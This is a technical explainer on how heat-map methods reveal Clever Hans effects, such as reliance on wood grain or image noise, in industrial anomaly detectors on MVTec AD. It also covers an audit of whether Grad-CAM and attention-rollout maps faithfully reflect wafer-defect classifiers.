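The kernel density detector scores an image by a softened minimum of its squared pixel distances to stored images of sound products. If $h_j$ is the squared distance to stored image $j$, the anomaly score is

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j e^{-\gamma h_j}$$

For example, with three stored images at squared distances of 4, 5 and 9, and with $\gamma = 1$, the score is 3.68, slightly below the smallest of the three. A larger $\gamma$ brings the score closer to 4, and a smaller one gives the more distant images more influence.

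Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) explain in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* why the minimum distance suits this task. An image is anomalous only if it resembles none of the stored images, so even its smallest distance to them must be large.

The autoencoder in the study encodes each MVTec AD image as 512 numbers. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, $\|x - r(x)\|^2$.

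The deep one-class detector measures distance in a network's output instead of in pixels. Its score is $\|\phi(x)\|^2$, where the network $\phi$ should place sound products near zero and defective ones further away. For MVTec AD, Kauffmann and colleagues took VGG-16, already trained to classify images, and removed its classification layer. They then rescaled the remaining 4,096 outputs so that directions in which sound products vary widely count for less. They tuned this rescaling for the best AUROC on a validation set that included some defects, but tuned the other two detectors on sound images alone.

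| Detector | Features | Distance to | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Raw pixels | Every stored sound image | Softened minimum |
| Autoencoder | Raw pixels | The rebuilt copy | None |
| Deep one-class | Outputs of VGG-16 | A fixed centre | None |

### From the score back to the pixels

Because all three detectors fit this scheme, Kauffmann and colleagues could explain them with one procedure, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. Input gradients would have worked poorly. As they pointed out in their 2018 paper, the gradient of a distance doesn't grow as an image moves further from the stored ones, and it vanishes between groups of defect-free images, where the anomaly score reaches a local peak.

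For the density detector, the procedure begins by dividing the score among the stored images. Image $j$ receives the share

$$\frac{e^{-\gamma h_j}}{\sum_i e^{-\gamma h_i}}$$

In the example above, the shares are 73%, 27% and less than 1%, so the nearest image accounts for about 2.68 of the 3.68. The procedure then divides that amount among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from the stored image. A pixel that contributes 3 of the 4 units of squared distance gets three quarters of 2.68, or about 2.0. A pixel's value in the heat map is the sum of the amounts it gets from all the stored images.

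The autoencoder compares the image only with its reconstruction, so its map is the squared difference at each pixel. For the deep one-class detector, the procedure treats the network's squared outputs as relevance and passes them back through VGG-16. Kauffmann and colleagues adjusted the usual rule for sharing relevance to favour positive contributions, because they had found that this makes the maps more robust.

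### The Clever Hans score

The score is the image AUROC minus the cosine similarity between the map and the defect mask, both in percent:

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = 100\left(\text{AUROC} - \frac{\sum_p R^{+}_p M_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p (R^{+}_p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p M_p^2}}\right)$$

Here $R^{+}_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, and $M_p$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The score can range from −100 to 100. A value near 100 means the detector ranks the images almost perfectly while its map misses the defects.

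Kauffmann and colleagues published the AUROCs and the three highest Clever Hans scores for each detector, so subtracting a score from the matching AUROC gives the map's agreement with the mask. On toothbrushes, for example, the deep detector has an AUROC of 96.4 and a score of 76.0, so the agreement is 20.4.

| Detector and category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Agreement of map and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
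| Kernel density, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Kernel density, grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| Kernel density, zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder, grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder, wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class, screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class, zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

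The deep detector had the best AUROC in 13 of the 15 categories, but it also produced the three highest Clever Hans scores. Wood was one of the exceptions. The density detector came first there, which is surprising because it only compares raw pixels. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), by some of the same researchers, compared nine detectors and also ranked the density detector first on wood.

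### What the maps highlighted

On wood, the density detector's map mainly highlighted the stripes of the grain, although the defects were small holes. On a bottle seen from above, the autoencoder's map highlighted fine details on the outer part, although there was a large contamination in the centre. On an open zipper, the deep detector's map was brightest where the fabric met the white background, not at the opening.

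The digits gave similar results. In one example, the inside of a digit had turned from white to black, and the autoencoder's map marked only the outline. In another, the border of the image had turned white, and the deep detector's map marked only the edges of the new stripes and where they interacted with the digit. These examples are less convincing as failures, because a detector that responds to the edge of a stripe is using at least some of the real anomaly.

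The bottle example is ambiguous too. The procedure treats the autoencoder's copy as fixed, but the network computes every part of the copy from the whole image. The contamination in the centre could therefore have spoiled the copy of the rim and made the rim bright in the map. Painting out the contamination and running the detector again would show whether this happened, but Kauffmann and colleagues relied on the maps alone. They also picked their examples from the categories with the highest scores, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

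### Weaknesses built into the detectors

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the failures come mainly from the structure of each detector, not from accidents in the data.

Their argument about the density detector starts from a property of images with very many pixels, which is that the distances between random pairs tend to become similar. Each squared distance is then the average distance plus a small deviation. For small $t$, $e^t \approx 1+t$ and $\log(N+t) \approx \log N + t/N$. These approximations turn the softened minimum over $N$ stored images into a plain average of the distances, which leaves

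$$o(x) \approx \|x - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the sound images. So the detector largely measures how far a new image is from an average one. Averaging many planks blurs their grain away, and every real plank then differs from the average along its whole length. In an invented plank of 10,000 pixels, grain that differs from the average by 0.1 everywhere adds about 100 to the score, while a hole of 50 pixels that differ by 0.6 adds 18.

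The approximation works only if $\gamma$ times each deviation is small. With a larger $\gamma$, the nearest stored plank dominates the score, but its grain is unlikely to match the new plank's either.

An autoencoder can go wrong when its copy of a defective image looks nothing like a sound product, because the difference between image and copy then includes many details unrelated to the defect. Kauffmann and colleagues think the network could rebuild the contamination in the bottle picture more easily than some sound details at the edge. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* mentions an extreme case in which an autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds an entirely black image well, so the anomaly causes little reconstruction error.

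The deep detector's weakness comes from its features. To classify images well, a network has to become insensitive to many changes that don't affect the class. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that this almost surely makes it less sensitive to some kinds of defect. In their explanation, the features respond strongly to the edge of the zipper fabric and much less to the open part of the zipper.

Other spurious features come from correlations in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers because they correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) that deep one-class anomaly detectors can similarly rely on watermarks. Better-balanced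 images should help in such cases by removing the correlation, but more pictures of defect-free planks probably wouldn't stop the density detector from responding to grain. In a later study of a detector that relied on image noise, Kauffmann and colleagues again attributed the problem more to the model than to the data.

### Why the grain might still have helped

However, structure can't fully explain the result on wood. The density detector learned only from sound planks, so it couldn't have learned a link between grain and defects. If the grain adds about 100 to the score of every plank, sound or defective, it doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends on differences between images. The 18 points from the hole then determine the ranking, even though they make up only 15% of the heat map, which divides up the whole score of one image.

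The grain can produce correct rankings only if the defective planks in the test set also have more unusual grain than the sound ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* draws this conclusion and attributes the high AUROC to a spurious correlation in the test set. The detector responds to grain because of its structure, but whether this improves the ranking depends on the planks in the test set.

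The researchers then changed the detector so that it in effect blurred the images horizontally before computing distances, which weakened the vertical stripes. The average cosine similarity with the masks rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and the AUROC fell from 94.7 to 87. They regard 87 as a more realistic estimate of how the detector would perform on new wood.

The AUROC fell when the grain was weakened, which supports the researchers' account, because weakening background should not have lowered it. But a blur can also soften small holes, although the researchers describe the defects as intact. New pictures that break the correlation, such as striped planks without defects and defective planks without stripes, would test the account directly. The review recommends adding such pictures to the data as one way to improve a detector.

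### Problems with the score

The Clever Hans score is the difference between AUROC and cosine similarity, which have different chance levels. Chance is always 50 for AUROC, but for cosine similarity it depends on the size of the mask. If a map is equally bright everywhere and the mask covers a fraction $f$ of the image, their similarity is $\sqrt{f}$. That is 10% for a defect covering 1% of the image and 50% for one covering a quarter of it. A detector that guesses and produces a flat map would have a Clever Hans score of 40 on the small defect and 0 on the large one.

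By the same formula, a flat map would match the deep detector's agreement of 20.4 on toothbrushes if the defects covered about 4% of the image. Scoring maps against masks from other images, as Deng did with screen prints and magnetic tiles, would provide the missing baseline.

The score can also be high for a detector that hardly works. The density detector's third-highest score on the digits was 31.0, for digits with spatter, but its AUROC there was 44.5, worse than guessing. On zippers, it scored 53.7 with an AUROC of only 61.4. In both cases, the detector gave too few correct answers to be described as right for the wrong reasons.

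Small defects raise the score even when the map points to the right place. Suppose that two detectors both have a perfect AUROC, and that each map is a uniform spot covering the whole defect plus a margin:

| Defect | Size of defect | Size of spot | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short scratch | 20 pixels | 500 pixels | 0.20 | 80 |
| Large stain | 2,000 pixels | 3,000 pixels | 0.82 | 18 |

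An engineer who ranked products by this score would investigate the scratch detector first, though both detectors may be using the defect.

Finally, an inaccurate map makes a good detector look bad, because the score measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* acknowledges that researchers can often rewrite a detector as several equivalent networks, and that the relevance map depends on which one they choose. The maps for the density detector and the autoencoder follow fairly directly from their formulas. The deep detector's map depends on a long series of approximations through VGG-16, so the detector's high Clever Hans scores may partly reflect errors in the explanation.

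Li and colleagues also stress the need for faithful explanations in their search for Clever Hans cases among classifiers. They looked for images that a classifier labelled with high confidence based on the wrong feature, then found other images where the same kind of feature led the classifier to report an object that wasn't there. These mistakes are useful evidence because they show that the feature affects the output.

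### Averaging the detectors

Since the three detectors have different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them into an ensemble, a model that merges the outputs of several others. They rescaled each detector's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training images, and then took the average:

$$o_{\text{ensemble}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(o_{\text{density}} + o_{\text{autoencoder}} + o_{\text{deep}}\right)$$

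If the deep detector gives a defect a rescaled score of 9 and the other two give it 0, the average is 3, still well above that of a typical sound product. The ensemble can therefore raise an alarm when only one detector responds strongly. To explain an alarm, the procedure divides the relevance among the three detectors according to their scores and passes each share back to the pixels as before.

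Averaged over the MVTec AD categories, the ensemble had a lower AUROC than the deep detector but also a smaller Clever Hans effect. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first of the four models on the two measures together, though they show the averages only in a plot. The lower AUROC isn't surprising, because two thirds of the ensemble's weight goes to much weaker models. The AUROCs they report for single categories average 87.9 for the deep detector, 63.6 for the density detector and 63.1 for the autoencoder. On zippers, the autoencoder's AUROC is 35.0, so it usually gives defective products lower anomaly scores than sound ones.

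The smaller Clever Hans effect is harder to interpret, because the score also falls when AUROC falls. If a detector's AUROC drops from 88 to 80 while its map agreement stays at 25, its Clever Hans score improves from 63 to 55, though its evidence is no better. The blur on wood lowered the score from 60.7 to 49, and the worse AUROC accounted for 7.7 of those 11.7 points.

The ensemble's maps provide some separate support. They drew on a broader range of features than the single detectors' maps and overlapped the defects more often, although Kauffmann and colleagues concede that the ensemble's maps were still relatively far from the masks. The researchers expect this broader evidence to help with new defects, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

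Averaging also can't cancel a weakness that several members share. Wood and grid are among the three worst categories for both the density detector and the autoencoder. On grid, the deep detector has an AUROC of 52.4, so it can do little to correct the other two.

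## An anomaly detector that relied on fine image noise

Fine noise spread over a whole photograph is harder to notice in a heat map than wood grain or the edge of a zipper, because no single pixel stands out. In their 2024 preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues found a detector that drew part of its anomaly score from such noise, tested the finding by changing the noise, and then corrected the detector with a blur. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute to which most of the researchers belong, has since announced the work's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

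### D2Neighbors and PatchCore

D2Neighbors is essentially the density detector that Kauffmann and colleagues studied in 2020. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared pixel distances between a new image and the stored images of defect-free products. In the new study, they set the softness so that the weight is spread, on average, over the equivalent of a quarter of the stored images, or about 15 of the 60 training images for toothbrushes.

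The researchers kept the five MVTec AD categories in which D2Neighbors had an F1 score above 0.9: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms in one number,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of defective images that raise an alarm, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed defects. A high F1 can be easy to reach. The toothbrush test set has 30 defective images and 12 sound ones, so a detector that calls every toothbrush defective gets 60/72, or 0.83.

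*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, the detector that matches patches of a new image to stored patches of defect-free products. It describes each patch using features from the middle layers of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, because the last layers lose local detail and are too specialised in natural images. It also averages each position's features with those of its neighbours, which makes the description less sensitive to small shifts.

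The patches from all the defect-free training images form a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which uses PatchCore as its baseline, takes 784 patches from each image, so a category with 200 to 300 training images has about 200,000 entries. PatchCore shrinks the bank by repeatedly picking the patch furthest from those it has already kept, which preserves rare but normal patches. Shrinking the bank loses little accuracy. Roth and colleagues report an average image AUROC on MVTec AD of 99.1% with a quarter of the bank and 99.0% with a hundredth of it.

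Leaving out a final adjustment for how isolated the matching stored patch is, PatchCore's score is

$$o(x) = \max_k \min_j \|\phi_k(x) - m_j\|$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ describes patch $k$ of the new image and $m_j$ is a stored patch. The minimum finds the best match for each patch, and the maximum picks the patch whose best match is worst. If one patch is at distance 5 and the other 783 are at distance 1, the score is 5. Adding up the distances would give 788, nearly all of it from ordinary patches.

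### Small differences across the background

D2Neighbors adds up its differences over all the pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues used relevance propagation to map how much each pixel contributed to the score. Most of the score came from the real defect, but a "non-negligible part" came from irrelevant background.

Faint differences can add up to a large total, as in the earlier example with 1,000 background pixels. Suppose a scratch covers 200 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. If each scratch pixel has a squared difference of 0.25, the scratch adds 50 to the squared distance. If noise gives every pixel a squared difference of 0.001, it adds about another 50. A scratch pixel is still about 250 times as bright as a background pixel on the heat map, so the map looks right even though about half of the squared distance comes from noise.

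An engineer who added up the map's values inside and outside the defect mask would see the even split, but not whether the outside half came from noise, uneven lighting or a slightly misaligned part.

### Splitting the score by frequency

Kauffmann and colleagues explained the score in terms of frequencies as well as pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are patterns that change from one pixel to the next.

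They put two extra layers in front of the detector. One applies the transform $T$ and the next applies its inverse:

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The inverse exactly undoes the transform, so the detector receives the same image and gives the same score without being retrained. Between the two steps, the image is represented as frequencies, and relevance propagation can assign the score to them.

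The idea comes from *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023), which developed it for sound and other signals. One network in the paper identified a speaker's sex from a voice recording. Mapping the relevance over time explained nothing, because it was spread rather evenly over the loud parts. The frequency version of the same explanation showed that the network used a base tone between 180 and 200 hertz and its overtones, which are typical of female voices. The total relevance was the same in both versions.

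A picture with two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a new image differs from a stored one by 3 at the left pixel and by 1 at the right, so the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The low-frequency pattern has the same value at both pixels and the high-frequency pattern has opposite values. The differences (3, 1) are therefore the sum of a low-frequency part (2, 2) and a high-frequency part (1, −1). Multiplying each pixel's difference by its two parts gives the joint explanation:

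| | Low frequency | High frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Right pixel | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The right-hand column is the ordinary pixel map, and the bottom row is the explanation by frequency alone. The −1 arises because the high-frequency part at the right pixel has the opposite sign to the actual difference there.

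For a full image, let $d = x - u_j$ be the difference between the new image $x$ and stored image $u_j$, and let $v_k$ be the DCT's wave pattern number $k$, scaled to length 1. The contribution of pixel $i$ at frequency $k$ to the squared distance is

$$d_i\, v_{k,i} \sum_{i'} v_{k,i'}\, d_{i'}$$

The patterns are orthogonal, so the contributions from all frequencies sum to $d_i^2$. The procedure converts these contributions into shares of stored image $j$'s score, then sums these shares over all stored images.

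The joint maps attributed the background's contribution mostly to high frequencies, while the defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. Other parts of the score came from the border of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes of the wood and the individual hairs of the toothbrush. None of these features normally indicates a defect, though the hairs and print are not noise in the usual sense because they belong to the product.

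Kauffmann and colleagues averaged their frequency explanations over defective images only. The averages therefore show which frequencies contribute to a high score, but these may not be the frequencies that distinguish it from the score of a sound part. Frequency is also only one of the cues that ordinary heat maps handle badly. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions others, such as an image's colour profile.

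### Testing the diagnosis by changing the resizing

If fine noise adds to the score, removing it should lower the score even when the defect is still there. Kauffmann and colleagues removed noise by changing how they shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels.

They had built the detectors with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for every new pixel and discards the rest. Detail too fine for the smaller image then appears as a false pattern, an error known as aliasing. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second pixel produces all zeros or all ones, depending on the starting pixel, while averaging the pixels in pairs gives 0.5 throughout.

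Antialiasing prevents this by blurring the image before discarding pixels. The blurring also weakens noise. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging 16 pixels cuts its strength to a quarter, while picking one of the 16 does not weaken it.

A factory could easily make such a change by accident. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared common image-processing libraries and found that some antialias by default and others don't. Replacing one library with another could therefore change every image the detector receives, even if the camera stays the same.

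With antialiased test images, D2Neighbors' average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were cleaner. PatchCore's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. PatchCore takes the maximum over patches, which keeps noise from adding up across the image, but the noise inside each patch still affects that patch's features.

PatchCore's worst result was on toothbrushes, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Retuning the alarm threshold for the best F1 on the new images would have given at least 0.83, because a very low threshold flags every toothbrush as defective. The detectors evidently kept a threshold that suited the old images. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise explain that D2Neighbors misses more defects because removing the high frequencies lowers the scores of all images, which puts more defects below the threshold.

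### Other ways of measuring distance

D2Neighbors squares each pixel difference. Kauffmann and colleagues also tried the absolute difference (the ℓ1 norm) and the fourth power (the ℓ4 norm). The higher the power, the more a few large differences outweigh many small ones. In the example above, the scratch pixels differ by 0.5 and the background pixels by about 0.032, which gives the background shares below. The F1 scores below are measured averages.

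| Each difference enters as | Background share in the example | F1, old resizing | F1, antialiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 94% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Square | 50% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Fourth power | 0.4% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

All three versions work about equally well on the old images. As the diagnosis predicts, the versions more sensitive to small background differences lose more performance when the noise disappears. The effect is clearest for capsules, which lie on a slightly rough surface that produces noise all over the picture. Their F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45 with absolute differences but only from 0.90 to 0.88 with fourth powers.

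However, the fourth-power version did slightly to clearly worse than the squared one on bottles, pills and toothbrushes after the change, so its higher average comes from capsules and wood. It also lost more than expected from the example. Perhaps nearest-neighbour resizing leaves some speckles as strong as a defect, or antialiasing also weakened real defects.

### Blurring the input

Kauffmann and colleagues corrected the detectors by adding a first layer that applies a Gaussian blur to every image. The layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average over an 11-by-11-pixel square, in which nearby pixels count most. They added it before training, so it blurs the stored images and the new ones in the same way.

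With the blur, D2Neighbors had an F1 of 0.94 on the old images and 0.93 on the antialiased ones. PatchCore had 0.97 and 0.96. The change in resizing caused no measurable drop for the versions with absolute differences and fourth powers, which had 0.92 and 0.93.

| Category | D2Neighbors, old | Antialiased | Antialiased, with blur | PatchCore, old | Antialiased | Antialiased, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
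| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The toothbrush results cast doubt on one of the study's explanations. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing may have weakened the thin bent hairs, which are the actual defect, until PatchCore's network no longer responded to them. But the extra blur makes the hairs fainter still, and PatchCore classified the blurred toothbrushes almost perfectly. It seems more likely that PatchCore made errors because it was judging smooth new images against a memory bank and a threshold made from rough ones. The researchers' other suggestion, that blurred images pass through the network's layers more cleanly, fits the result better.

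The correction needs no labels beyond knowing that the training images show sound products, which an anomaly detector requires anyway. Computing the pixel and frequency maps needs no labels either. Deciding that a bright region is irrelevant requires a defect mask or somebody who knows where the defect is. Measuring F1 requires a sound or defective label for every test image, and so does choosing a threshold by F1, as Roth and colleagues did when they counted PatchCore's errors. An engineer also needs some examples of defects to tell whether a given blur is too strong.

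Instead of blurring, an engineer could respond to a change in resizing by shrinking the stored images in the new way and rebuilding the detector, or by resetting the threshold with a fresh batch of sound parts, much as Deng set alarm thresholds from sound images alone. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to correct the underlying model so that it stays robust, because engineers would have to repeat a downstream fix for each new task that uses the model. A lasting correction is probably most valuable against changes that nobody notices, such as a software update that alters a default setting.

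### Whether the noise had helped

The noise doesn't seem to have predicted the label, unlike the tray colour in the earlier example. Filtering out the noise and rebuilding the detector raised D2Neighbors' F1 on the old images from 0.92 to 0.94, so it can't have contributed much to the correct answers. The noise may mainly have added an offset to the score of every image, sound or defective.

In the earlier example, noise and scratch each add 50, so an undamaged part scores 50 and a scratched one 100. Antialiasing removes the noise from the new image but not from the stored ones, which roughly halves the noise's contribution if the noise in the two images is unrelated. The undamaged part then scores about 25 and the scratched part about 75. With a threshold of 80, the detector now misses the scratch. The scratched part still scores higher, so a threshold of 50 would separate the two again.

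Image AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, so measuring it before and after the change would show how much of the damage came from an offset in the scores and how much from a loss of discrimination. F1 at a fixed threshold combines the two. Kauffmann and colleagues call the reliance on noise a Clever Hans effect. The term describes what makes up the score better than it explains why the detector's answers were correct, but the missed defects matter to the factory either way.

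More training images probably wouldn't help either, because the noise in a new photograph is unrelated to the noise in the stored ones. Kauffmann and colleagues contrast D2Neighbors, which has no mechanism for filtering out uninformative frequencies, with supervised networks, which learn to do so from labelled examples.

### When blurring erases a real defect

The blur works if defects are coarser than the noise. That was true for these five categories, where the frequency maps showed most of the defect evidence at middle frequencies. But the researchers chose these categories because a plain pixel comparison did well on them, and that selection may favour large, obvious defects. They didn't test the blur on the other ten categories, which include screws and metal grids.

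How much a blur costs depends on the size and shape of the defect. The table below gives the share of the total squared difference that survives an 11-by-11 Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. (That width is an assumption for the example, since the size of the square alone doesn't determine it.)

| Difference from the stored image | Share left after the blur |
|---|---|
| Noise, independent from pixel to pixel | 2% |
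| Spot of a single pixel | 2% |
| Long scratch, one pixel wide | 14% |
| Stain, 20 by 20 pixels | 79% |

Relative to the noise, the stain is about 39 times as strong after blurring as before, and the scratch about 7 times. The spot is no stronger, because a single deviating pixel contains all frequencies equally, as noise does, so no blur can suppress the noise and keep the spot. On a product whose defects are pinholes or specks of dust, this correction could therefore remove the defects along with the noise.

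PatchCore's results on wood may be a small example of this. The blur lowered its F1 on wood from 0.98 to 0.95 with the old images and from 0.96 to 0.95 with the antialiased ones. Wood was the only category in which PatchCore did worse with the blur after the resizing change. Some of the wood defects are small holes, but differences of 0.01 to 0.03 might equally be due to chance.

The sizes in the table refer to the shrunken image, so an engineer can protect fine defects by shrinking the photograph less. If the software shrinks the image to a quarter of its width, a scratch four pixels wide in the original becomes one pixel wide, and 14% of it survives the blur. At full size, about 49% survives the same blur. Going back to nearest-neighbour resizing is a poor way to keep such detail, because at the same reduction a vertical scratch one pixel wide in the original has only a one-in-four chance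 of falling on a column that the software keeps.

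## Testing whether heat maps of semiconductor wafers reflect the classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues checked their diagnosis of image noise by changing the images and measuring the effect on the detector. Researchers who classify defects on semiconductor wafers often skip this check and judge their heat maps by eye. Khatun, Farid and colleagues (2026), for example, describe their wafer classifier as transparent and report that its heat maps align with the shape of the defects. Lee, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, noticed that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the centre of the defect when their model was right, and surrounding noise or edges when it was wrong. An inspector could treat highlighted noise or edges as a warning sign, but only if the maps reflect what the classifier relied on. In May 2026, Sibo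 Jia, Zihang Zhao and Kunrong Li published *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which tests this with perturbations.

### Wafer maps and production lots

A wafer is a semiconductor disc that carries many chips, called dies. A wafer map is a grid that records each die as working or failed, with a third value for the background around the disc. The classifier has to identify the pattern that the failed dies form, such as a ring around the edge or a scratch.

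WM-811K is a public collection of 811,457 wafer maps. Human experts have labelled 172,950 of them, using eight classes for defect patterns (centre, doughnut, edge-local, edge ring, local, near-full, random and scratch) and a ninth, "none", which accounts for about 85% of the labelled maps. A "none" wafer may still contain failed dies, as long as they form no systematic pattern. Because a classifier that always predicted "none" would have high accuracy, Jia and colleagues rely on measures such as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the nine classes with equal weight, however rare the class.

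Factories process wafers in lots, usually of 25, and wafers from one lot often share a defect. If a lot were split between the training and test sets, a model could score well by recognising patterns specific to that lot. Jia and colleagues therefore assigned whole lots to training (70% of the data), validation (15%) or testing (15%). This prevents most of the leakage, but perhaps not all. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) found 92 identical maps in both the training and test parts of the split that comes with the dataset, even though the two parts share no lots.

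### Four classifiers and their maps

Jia and colleagues resized every wafer map to 64 by 64 pixels and trained four classifiers from scratch, each from three random starting points. Two of them, ResNet18 with added attention modules and DenseNet121, are convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer in which all 256 image patches exchange information through 12 layers. An additional summary token collects information from the patches, and the final decision depends on this token alone.

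Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but its patches exchange information only within small windows, and it merges neighbouring patches in stages. It ends with a small spatial grid, as a convolutional network does, and has no summary token. The researchers therefore used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny and the convolutional networks, and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny.

If $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over the attention heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, rollout for a model with $L$ layers is

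$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The summary token's row of $R$ is the heat map. For example, suppose a model has two layers and two patches, A and B. In the first layer, patch A attends only to patch B, and the summary token attends only to itself. Patch A then holds a mixture of half its own information and half B's. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to A, so its mixture is half its own information, a quarter A's and a quarter B's. A map of the second layer's attention would highlight only A, but rollout assigns A and B equal weight.

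### The deletion test

Jia and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion score is the area under the curve that the class probability follows as pixels disappear, most important first,

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid \text{image without its top fraction } f)\,df$$

where $c$ is the class that the model predicted for the intact image. A smaller area is better. Two invented maps of the same wafer show the difference:

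| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.231 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.544 |

The area is the sum of each quarter's average height times its width. For map A, that is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.231. Removing a quarter of the pixels nearly destroys the prediction with map A but hardly affects it with map B.

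In the insertion test, a larger area is better. The researchers set missing pixels to zero in both tests, so insertion began with an empty image instead of a blurred one. Zero stands for background in a wafer map, so deleting a die amounts to cutting it out of the wafer. They acknowledge that this can leave holes in the middle of a wafer, which the classifier has never encountered.

### Grad-CAM did no better than a random order

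The audit used 198 test wafers for each trained model, 22 from each class. These are the averages over the three training runs:

| Classifier and map | Macro-F1 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank correlation of map and failed dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.318 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.037 |
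| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.015 |

Deletion scores, like overlap scores, need to be compared with chance. Jia and colleagues measured the chance level by deleting pixels in random order from one trained model of each type. ResNet18 scored 0.498 with random deletion and 0.486 with Grad-CAM, while DenseNet121 scored 0.508 and 0.544. For these two networks, the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest mattered about as much as pixels chosen at random. Rollout scored 0.221 on ViT-Tiny, much better than the 0.480 from random deletion. Zeroing the 10% of pixels that Rollout ranked highest lowered ViT-Tiny's confidence by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.05 for ResNet18 with Grad-CAM.

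Grad-CAM seems to have done so badly because its maps barely changed from wafer to wafer, so they couldn't show where the evidence was on a particular wafer. Without the wafer drawn underneath, ResNet18's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. DenseNet121's blobs were usually in one of the lower corners. Such maps can still score well on stability, which measures how similar a map remains after small rotations, shifts and added noise. DenseNet121's maps had a stability of 0.89, slightly above rollout's 0.85.

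Coarse resolution probably contributes. Swin-Tiny's final grid has only 2 by 2 cells for these small images. Standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor of 32, so their Grad-CAM maps may also have had just four cells. That would explain why the blobs filled whole quadrants.

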